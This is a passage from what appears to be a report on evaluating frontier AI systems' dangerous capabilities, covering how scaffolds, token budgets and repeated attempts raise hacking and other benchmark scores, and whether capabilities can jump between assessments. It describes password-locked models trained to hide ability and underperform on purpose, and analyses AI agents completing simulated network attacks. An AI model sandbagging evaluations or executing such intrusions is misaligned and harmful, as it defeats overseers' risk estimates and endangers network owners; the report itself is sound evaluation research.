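The public record is thinnest in the domains that worry developers most. The best case for a closed model is from 2024 and uses InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level. In each exercise the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Published scores rose quickly:

- 2023: GPT-4 solved 40 of 100.
- March 2024: Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0.
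- September 2024: a scaffold called EnIGMA reached 72 of 100.
- December 2024: Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported 81 of 85.

This series fails the fixed-weights test because both the models and the number of tasks changed. Dropping 15 tasks that the testers couldn't run raises GPT-4's score from 40% to 47%, with the same 40 tasks solved.

The experiments within the December paper are more useful because they all use the same 85 tasks. In a scaffold like the original, GPT-4o solved 26 with one attempt at each task and 43 with ten. Turtayev and colleagues then had the model reason before each command, showed it the full history of its work, installed common hacking tools and let it take 30 steps instead of 10. With these changes and five attempts at each task, GPT-4o solved 79. Using o1-preview, a newer reasoning model, to write the plan added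 only two more.

Newer models explain little of the rise from 40 to 81 solved tasks. In the old scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks and the older GPT-4 solved 40, though GPT-4o may have made better use of the new scaffold than GPT-4 would have. No single change to the scaffold was decisive either. Removing the extra tools reduced the number of solved tasks by 3, going back to 10 steps by 4, and turning off a feature that forces the model to format its commands correctly by 8. A small team made these improvements in a matter of weeks, about four months after OpenAI released that version of GPT-4o.

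Some of the answers may have been in the training data. Agents occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other exercises, and when the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those nine exercises were easy enough to solve in a step or two. Even if all nine flags came from memory and none of the earlier score did, GPT-4o would still have gained 44 tasks.

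Turtayev and colleagues also cite Project Naptime, in which Google's Project Zero security team used a better agent to raise scores on one of Meta's hacking tests from 5% to 100% and on another from 24% to 76%. Their summary doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell from it whether the weights were the same.

The closest hacking results from 2025 and 2026 each fall short of showing that a released model's capabilities grew over time. *CyberGym* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds and found similar success rates, but the scaffolds succeeded on different tasks. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone, and an attacker can try all four. Some of that gain may come from having four attempts, and it is again a difference between scaffolds rather than growth over time.

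In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and let an agent rewrite its own scaffold after each failure. On university-level hacking challenges, the score of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, rose from 20.3% with 16 plain attempts to 35.5%. However, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that even fine-tuning OpenAI's gpt-oss for hacking, which changes its weights, improved its performance very little.

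The record is this short for several reasons. Developers retire closed models, often before anyone has thought to rerun them with better tools. They also keep many of their tests for dangerous capabilities secret, so that models can't learn the answers and attackers can't learn from the tasks. Outsiders with a better scaffold therefore can't run it on those tests, and the developer's own team has usually moved on to the next model. People who build scaffolds also have little reason to test older models, because the newest model gives them the best score. Public tests may become too easy to measure further gains. InterCode-CTF, for example, had four unsolved tasks left after December 2024.

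### How large, how fast and how typical

Six cases pass the fixed-weights test, some with reservations:

| Model and test | Before | After | Time since release | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-bench | 1.3% | 12.5% | about six months | the first set-up couldn't run code |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 26 of 85 | 79 of 85 | about four months | one attempt before, five after |
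| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | under a month | cost rose nearly 40 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 42% | 78% | about a week | the first scaffold suited it badly |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% | 48% | about three months | the system could also call Deep Think |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | weeks | the developer ran the test |

The six gains range from 11 to 62 percentage points. With a more reasonable starting point, the gain falls to 7 points for GPT-4 Turbo with a command line, on the smaller set of problems, and to 42 points for GPT-4o with several attempts both before and after. Five of the six gains are larger than the 15-point gap the imaginary company left for Larch, although points on different tests aren't equivalent.

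Turning these figures into a monthly growth rate would be a mistake. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points in about a week because somebody tried a different tool that week, Claude Code, which already existed when Anthropic released the model. OpenAI's two settings were also already in its products. In the sum for Larch, such gains belong under headroom, *h*. The systems from Poetiq and Google are closer to the growth term, *g*, because people had to build something new, but the dates show only when they finished, not how fast a model improves in general.

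The cases are also a biased sample. Researchers are more likely to write up a scaffold that doubles a score than one that does nothing, and a report like this one is more likely to cite it. CORE-Bench gives a rough idea of the effect because its team also compared the two scaffolds on other Claude models. Claude Code raised the score by 14 points for Sonnet 4 and 18 for Sonnet 4.5, but lowered it by almost 10 for Opus 4.1. The average gain over all four models is about 15 points, less than half the headline gain.

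METR's comparisons are less open to this bias, because METR ran them to check its own scaffolds and published the results even though it saw no major improvement in any of the five models. Besides Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it had tried Claude Code with two older Claude models and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's scaffolds were already good, which suggests that a developer who has put serious work into elicitation should expect smaller gains from a new tool than those in the table. But METR tested only general programming tools, not systems built for a single kind of task, like Poetiq's, and a determined attacker could build such a system.

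## Estimating remaining headroom from elicitation effort

Even a developer that elicits carefully has to estimate what it missed, the *h* in the sum for Larch. Nobody can measure headroom directly, because that would take the better methods the testers didn't have. But testers can measure how fast the score rises as they try harder, and estimate from that how far it would rise for an attacker who tried harder still. The procedure has five steps:

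1. Choose a kind of effort to vary, such as tokens per attempt, number of attempts, fine-tuning examples or hours of engineering.
2. Measure the score at several levels of that effort, each several times the last, and keep everything else the same.
3. Fit a curve to the scores.
4. Extend the curve to the budget a realistic attacker would have.
5. Report the range of scores the data allow at that budget, as well as the best guess.

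### Tokens per attempt

Tokens are the easiest effort to vary, because one long run gives a score for every smaller budget too. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models work on each task for up to 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and recorded when each run first succeeded. The score at any budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. To see whether a curve has levelled off, they look at the last doubling of the budget:

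*g* = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

A model that scores 40% at 50 million tokens and 43% at 100 million gains 3 percentage points from doubling its tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, its *g* is about 10, or 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a *g* below 1 as a plateau.

The curves differ a great deal between subjects. On FrontierMath, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on average. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A developer therefore can't use a curve from mathematics or medicine to estimate headroom in hacking.

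The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of this team works, had already seen the same pattern in hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, and that about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lifted the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to 14. When AISI published its earlier report on hacking progress, its longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation.

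Choosing the attacker's token budget requires judging how much money an attacker would spend. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60, so $10,000 would buy about a thousand runs, and more each year as prices fall. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on these tests, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This cost falls at first as the token limit rises, then increases once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. An attacker short of money would stop near the lowest point, but the lowest point is a poor upper limit for a safety test because a well-funded attacker might spend more.

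### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try again from the beginning. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 2% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Just 35 attempts give slightly better than even odds.

This formula works for one task but gives badly wrong results when testers put an average score into it. Suppose a model solves an average of 2% of tasks on its first attempt. In one set of 100 tasks, it might have a 2% chance of solving each task. In another, it might have an 18.2% chance on each of ten tasks and a 0.2% chance on each of the other 90, which gives the same average.

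| Attempts per task | Solved, equal tasks | Solved, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 88% |

In the mixed set, the model soon solves the ten easier tasks, and after that progress depends on tasks it almost never gets right. Real test sets contain many levels of difficulty, which stretches the curve out further. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. In most cases coverage *c* roughly followed a power law:

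−ln *c* ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and test, and a smaller *b* means extra attempts help more slowly. The last column of this table gives the *b* calculated from the two scores in each row.

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Implied *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | 0.13 |
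| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | 0.26 |

The power law predicts that DeepSeek's model would solve about 70% of SWE-bench Lite problems with 2,500 attempts at each. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, 20 attempts at each would have solved 97%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the law appears. On each problem, the failure rate falls exponentially, as the formula for one task predicts. The average across problems follows a power law only if enough problems have success rates close to zero, and *b* depends on how many such problems there are. When researchers tried to get Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests, for example, every request eventually worked. With no group of nearly impossible requests, the success rate rose faster than any power law.

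The nearly impossible tasks are also the hardest to measure. If a model fails a task 100 times out of 100, its true chance of success could be zero, or it could be 1%, in which case an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues count the tasks with no successes, fit a distribution of success rates that would produce that many, and calculate the curve from it. On artificial data, where they knew the true value of *b*, this method estimated it with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage scores. On real data, they showed only that the two methods roughly agree when both have plenty of samples.

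Using coverage also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose one answer without knowing the solution, by majority vote or with a model that rates answers, the best improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%. An intruder usually knows when a break-in has worked, but someone following laboratory instructions may have no quick way to tell good ones from bad. Coverage may therefore overstate the value of repeated attempts in biological tests.

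Testers should vary both attempts and tokens, because the best way to divide a token budget depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, splitting the budget raised the score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it added only 3 points on average, and three of the newer models did worse, though that comparison used only twelve problems.

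### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI's test The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The test measures how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completes as its token budget grows. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the strongest models each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Most of the older models had ten or fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so their results above 10 million tokens are less certain.

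Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of its 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was next, with an average of 16 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later averaged about 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and AISI reports that it finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6. No model finished with a budget of fewer than 30 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

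The curves had levelled off for some models but not others. AISI first reported that models were still making progress at 100 million tokens and that it expected Mythos Preview to improve further with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues then applied their plateau test to five models. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex were still rising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it could get no further. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, at a high average that was still below 32 steps.

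These verdicts rest on very little data, since McFadyen and colleagues used only five runs per model. If one run had completed one more step between 50 million and 100 million tokens, the average would have risen by 0.6 percentage points, making *g* about 2, which counts as growth. The range also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its curves don't show how a model would do against a well-defended network.

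### Extending a curve beyond the data

Suppose a model scores 20%, 30% and 40% on 100 tasks at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, and the developer thinks an attacker could afford 1 billion. Let *x* be the number of tenfold increases above 1 million tokens. All three of these curves pass exactly through the three scores:

| Curve | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
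| Straight line: 20 + 10*x* | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 60%: 60 / (1 + 2^(1−*x*)) | 20% | 30% | 40% | 48% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 42%: 18 + 24 / (1 + 11^(1−*x*)) | 20% | 30% | 40% | 42% |

The last curve describes a test with 18 tasks that the model can solve on a tiny budget, 24 that it becomes able to solve at around 10 million tokens, and 58 that it can't solve on any budget. The three scores are consistent with this curve. It is 8 points below the straight line at 1 billion tokens and 18 points below it at 10 billion.

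Chance adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. If the model had one attempt at each of the 100 tasks and the straight line is the right shape, the 95% range for the line's forecast at 1 billion tokens is about 38% to 62%. A developer with a threshold at 45% therefore couldn't tell from these data whether the attacker would reach it.

Running the test at 1 billion tokens would be better than extrapolating to that budget. Only the 60 unsolved tasks need a longer run. If costs grow in line with tokens, AISI's figures suggest $200 to $1,200 per run, or $12,000 to $72,000 in total, which a company that trains frontier models can afford. Extrapolation makes sense only for budgets too large to test, and AISI still lists as an open question whether cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones.

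### Recovering a capability that researchers have hidden

When more elicitation effort stops raising a model's score, either the model or the testers' method may have reached its limit. To tell these apart, researchers need a model whose real ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by fine-tuning strong ones to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong answers without the password.

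By design, ordinary prompting produced only the weaker model's level of performance. On a multiple-choice test, the model was also trained to keep answering badly even when the prompt included a solved example, a common way to improve answers.

Fine-tuning worked much better. For programming and mathematics, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 examples did little better than four. The multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model less to learn from than a whole solution. In all three cases, performance came close to what the password unlocked.

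The exception was a task in which the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. A few examples again gave most of the gain, but performance then levelled off well below the model's known ability, probably because the model couldn't imitate the style of the example explanations well. When the researchers used examples written by the strong model itself, performance recovered almost completely. With examples from a weaker model, it also levelled off below the known ability, however many examples they added. A tester who saw only that performance had levelled off would have wrongly concluded that no headroom was left.

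Testers who have no good examples but can grade answers can use reinforcement learning. In experiments on small models with about 7 billion parameters, this recovered most of the hidden ability, provided that the model's starting answers were good enough to learn from. That condition matters for dangerous capabilities, because a model may eventually do things that no human can demonstrate. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't help to estimate what tools or a scaffold would add.

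### Hours of engineering

Engineering time is hard to put on a curve, because one good idea, like trying Claude Code on CORE-Bench, can add more than months of routine work. Guidelines from METR (2024) suggest another way to estimate what more work would achieve. Testers read the failed runs and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that works on almost any task. The model refuses on ethical grounds, for example, or a bug cuts off its instructions.
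- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt on others. A model that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

The testers first improve the model and its scaffold on a set of practice tasks until they have dealt with the main causes of failure. They then run the real test. If spurious failures remain, they fix them and run the task again, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures alone, and may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real.

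Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and 15 of its 60 failures come from refusals or bugs. Counting those 15 as successes gives a score of 55. This is probably too high, since some of those runs would have failed later for another reason, but overestimating the model's capability is the safer mistake. Fixing the refusals and bugs and letting the runs continue gives a more accurate score.

METR also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to beat that result, and someone later compares the model's actual performance with the forecast. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and had not yet carried out a full assessment this way. In 2026, it ran a check of this kind on its own scaffolds by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, and they compared well.

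### Methods that nobody has invented yet

All of these estimates assume that an attacker will use more of something the testers already have, but a new method can put the model on a different curve. For example, nobody could have predicted GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores in the Provider Adapter from its results in the Standard scaffold.

New methods can also make a plateau disappear. AISI says that extra tokens rarely changed results on hacking tests until late 2025, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models, with software that summarised their earlier work, could use 10 to 50 times the usual budget well. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of this came from the models and how much from the software. Testers who took the earlier plateaus as permanent would have set their budgets far too low.

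A developer can estimate how much new elicitation methods tend to add without knowing what they will be. It can compare its past forecasts with the best scores anyone later got from the same models, as METR recommends, and add the typical shortfall to its next estimate. For example, if outsiders had beaten its last ten forecasts by an average of 12 points, a forecast with no allowance for new methods would be hard to defend.

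This is sound in principle, but the allowance depends on the record of past gains, and the public record is short and biased towards large ones. A safety margin also has to hold in bad cases, so an average would be too low. Developers could build a better record by keeping old models and their tests available and paying outside teams to try new scaffolds on them. Until they do, the allowance for new methods will be mostly judgement, and a developer should report it separately from the headroom it has measured.

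## Can a dangerous capability appear suddenly between two assessments?

The sum for Larch assumed that capability grows by a steady amount each month, *g*, which a developer can estimate from earlier tests. If a model can go from useless to dangerous in one step, earlier tests give no such estimate, and a gap that looked wide can disappear before the next assessment. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether this happens. Part of the confusion comes from using the word "jump" for three different events:

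- A jump in skill is a sudden change in what a model has learned, such as a method for adding long numbers that it didn't have before.
- A jump in score is a sudden rise in a test result.
- A jump in danger is a sudden change in what people can do with a model, as when an attack that used to need a team of experts no longer does.

A score can jump while the skill behind it improves smoothly, and so can the danger.

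### Emergent abilities and how researchers score them

The dispute began when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which large models could do something that smaller ones couldn't. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, they called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

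One of their cases shows that developers can misjudge why a model fails a test. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at Word in Context, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with much the same design but about eight times the training compute.

Techniques for improving models can also be emergent, helping only models above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. In one experiment, fine-tuning models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer. So a developer can't assume that an enhancement that added nothing to its last model will add nothing to the next.

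All of these are jumps in score, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of them involve no jump in skill. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^*L*. For a five-token answer, as *p* rises smoothly, *p*^5 stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. When they rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers by counting wrong tokens, the sudden rise became a smooth one. Adding more test questions showed that even the small models had been doing slightly better than chance.

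They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed cases of sudden jumps. Over 92% of those cases came from two scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. They also created a jump on purpose, using a network that reconstructed images. Its errors shrank steadily, but it seemed to gain the ability all at once when they counted only the images with an error below a cutoff.

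Large gaps in size between models can also easily make steady growth look like a leap. The GPT-3 models available for these experiments had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the last step was a 26-fold increase.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already noted that on six of their tasks, small models were assigning more probability to the right answers well before their scores rose, but they couldn't tell from this when the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some published examples of emergent abilities are products of the scoring, not that language models can't have such abilities.

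### Thresholds that remain under better scoring

Some thresholds remain when researchers change the scoring method. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared the test results of more than 30 models, all trained from scratch, with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exams and two sets of school maths problems), models of every size scored at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored the exams by the probability the model gave to the right answer.

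After the threshold, however, scores climbed gradually. The difficulty for testers is that scores stay flat for a long stretch before it, so even a sensitive score can't help them foresee the rise. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

There is good evidence of real jumps in skill during training, though mostly in small models or early in a run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 models in which, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier parts of its prompt. Du and colleagues trained their largest model on 2.5 trillion tokens, so a jump at that point would fall within the first 0.2% of that run.

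In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that both sides could be partly right. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed among models of the same size. The seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. They then tested the models on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. As model size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

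Zhao and colleagues saw the same split in a real language model. They reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture containing 10% exam questions. Some copies scored near zero because they couldn't follow the multiple-choice format, and the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The two groups were still distinct on a continuous score.

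If frontier models behave this way, the one model a company trains can make a real jump in skill, even though the probability of that jump rises smoothly with size. The previous model may have lacked the skill partly by chance, so its failure is weaker evidence about its successor than it seems. Nobody knows whether these models vary this much, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times.

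Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use the word "emergence" differently. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some use it for sudden rises in accuracy and others for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train. An ability of the second kind can be surprising even if it developed gradually.

### Smooth skill, sudden danger

Even if every skill did improve smoothly, an attack that takes many steps could still become practical quite suddenly. AISI's simulated network attack, for example, has 32 steps. If a model must get every step right, each step has the same chance *p* of success, and failures are independent, then the model's chance of completing a 32-step attack is *p*^32.

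| Success per step | Average steps completed | Whole attack succeeds | At least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% | 99% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | nearly 100% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% leaves the attack very unlikely to work, but the smaller rise from 90% to 97% makes it eleven times as likely to succeed. If each try costs $100, that second rise cuts the average cost of a successful attack from about $2,900 to $265.

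Schaeffer and colleagues used this same arithmetic to explain how scores can jump when skill doesn't. A researcher scoring an addition test can choose whether to give credit for a nearly correct answer, but an intruder who fails at step 31 doesn't control the network, however anyone scores the attempt. So even where the argument about scoring shows that skill didn't jump, the danger may still have done so.

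How suddenly the danger appears depends on the attacker. A model with a 90% success rate per step fails about three of the 32 steps, so it is already useful to an expert who can do those steps by hand. At 97% it fails about one. The danger from experts therefore grows gradually as the model saves them more labour. A novice who can't repair a failed step gets nothing until the model can complete every step alone. Some attacks also do harm before they are complete, for example by stealing files halfway through, and their danger rises more smoothly than in the table.

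Gaining a single missing skill can produce a sharper change than any in the table. A model that succeeds at 31 of the steps 99% of the time but always fails the remaining one never completes the attack. If the next version succeeds at that step half the time, it completes the attack 37% of the time, although its average success rate per step has risen by less than 2 percentage points.

The assumption of equal, independent steps is only a rough guide. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to calculate the length of task that a model can finish half the time, which is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 23 at 97% and 69 at 99%. Its experiments show that the accuracy of real models changes during a long task, and that the models may correct their own mistakes.

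Evidence from METR's time horizons also suggests that a constant risk of failure is too simple. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured by how long a person would take. A model's 80% time horizon should then be about a third of its 50% horizon. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, had found it to be four to six times shorter. A curve in which the risk falls as the task goes on fits better:

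success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and κ is 1 if the risk of failure stays constant during the task and lower if it declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and reports that Ord has given up the idea of a constant risk. With κ at 0.7, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with METR's measurements. The model would complete 16% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% if the risk were constant. A safety team that assumed a constant risk would therefore underestimate the danger from long attacks.

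However, according to the same paper, the curve could have this shape either because the risk falls during each task or because some long tasks are easy and others are very hard. One run on each of many tasks can't distinguish these explanations, but repeated runs on the same tasks can.

### How far ahead forecasts can reach

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model is still at chance on the test. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial solution. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of data and found the loss *E* at which scores began to rise for each amount *D*. They then fitted this curve, in which *k*, *a* and *C* are constants:

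*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*a* + *C*

Extending the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives a forecast for a larger model without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues fitted the curve with a model of 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The method correctly forecast the threshold on all four tests. To see how much warning it could give, they repeated the forecast without the strongest checkpoints. On MMLU and a set of school maths problems, it still worked with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold, but on the other two tests it needed about half.

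Anthropic's earlier policy called for a new assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold, which happens to match a fourfold lead. At 16x a year, the lower of the rough estimates given earlier, effective compute grows fourfold in six months. At almost 100x a year, it takes less than four months. A twofold lead gives at most three months' notice, less than the four months Larch's developer needed to build its safeguards. Snell and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

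Forecasts can reach much further once some models have begun to succeed. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the published scores of 77 existing models instead of training new ones. Three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in those scores. Ruan and colleagues used only the weaker models to fit S-curves relating these factors to scores on harder tests, then predicted the stronger models' scores. Several abilities on Wei and colleagues' list followed a smooth but steep curve, which earlier studies had missed because they included too few models. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks from those of weaker models, and programming skill was the most informative measure.

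Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well on the four abilities the researchers highlight. But the check covered only four months and ended before OpenAI released o1, so it couldn't show whether the formulas still work after a change as large as reasoning training. The method also works only if some models already score at least slightly above chance.

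However, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved predictably as pre-training loss fell. Some of the rest improved suddenly, but others got worse, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. Small changes to a test could also greatly affect how predictable its scores were. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean trend in another, whose set-up differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A developer therefore has to show that scores on its own test are predictable before relying on a forecast from it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes that better scoring measures remove some of the irregularity but not all of it.

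A newer approach is to look inside the model for an early sign of a capability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed. In each, a component that attends to the previous token formed before the model learned to continue repeated patterns. The timing of this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained the ability, typically with a lead of 15% of training. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for something else, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs where researchers had prevented the model from gaining the ability. Nobody knows which components form before a model can plan a cyberattack, so developers can't yet use this method on the capabilities that worry them.

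Forecasts for agents also have to account for elicitation. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that by early 2026 agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would solve 87%. This 33-point gap is in addition to any error in the trend. They thought their forecast might be too low because it left out the recent growth in inference compute.

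### Three records from 2026

Epoch AI's index of general capability shows no jump. Extending the recent trend of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score gives about 165 for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 167, a difference well within the uncertainty of a single score. But the index averages many tests, so a sudden change in one of them may not show up.

Hacking may be an example. In May 2026 AISI reported that two new models had exceeded its 4.7-month doubling trend for the length of hacking tasks. This could mean that these two models took a single step up, that growth has become faster, or that AISI's trend line was always too low. Two models are too few to tell which. The results also don't show a jump in skill, since the calculation with steps implies that a small gain in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. Whatever the explanation, a developer that had set its margin by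 the old trend would have made it too small.

The sharpest rise is on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. The best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 30% in late July and 63% in early September. All three scores come from ARC Prize's Standard scaffold, so a change of scaffold doesn't explain the rise. A company that tested every six months could have seen 0.5% at one assessment and 63% at the next.

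That apparent jump may be steady growth measured at a few widely spaced points. On an S-curve with steady growth, the odds of success (the score divided by 100% minus the score) multiply by the same factor each month. Between March and July the odds on ARC-AGI-3 roughly tripled every month, and between July and September they grew almost as fast. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% also fell between the first two record scores. Three record scores from two companies can't prove that the curve is smooth, and the score measures efficiency as well as success. Still, the increase could have happened without a jump in skill, because a steep, smooth curve can cross almost its whole range within one assessment interval.

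### Seeing a jump before it arrives

Testers can get earlier warning by scoring partial progress. In the 32-step example, a model with 90% success per step has about a 70% chance of failing all ten attempts, so a tester who records only complete attacks will probably report zero. But the model completes more than twice as many steps on average as it did when its success rate per step was 80%.

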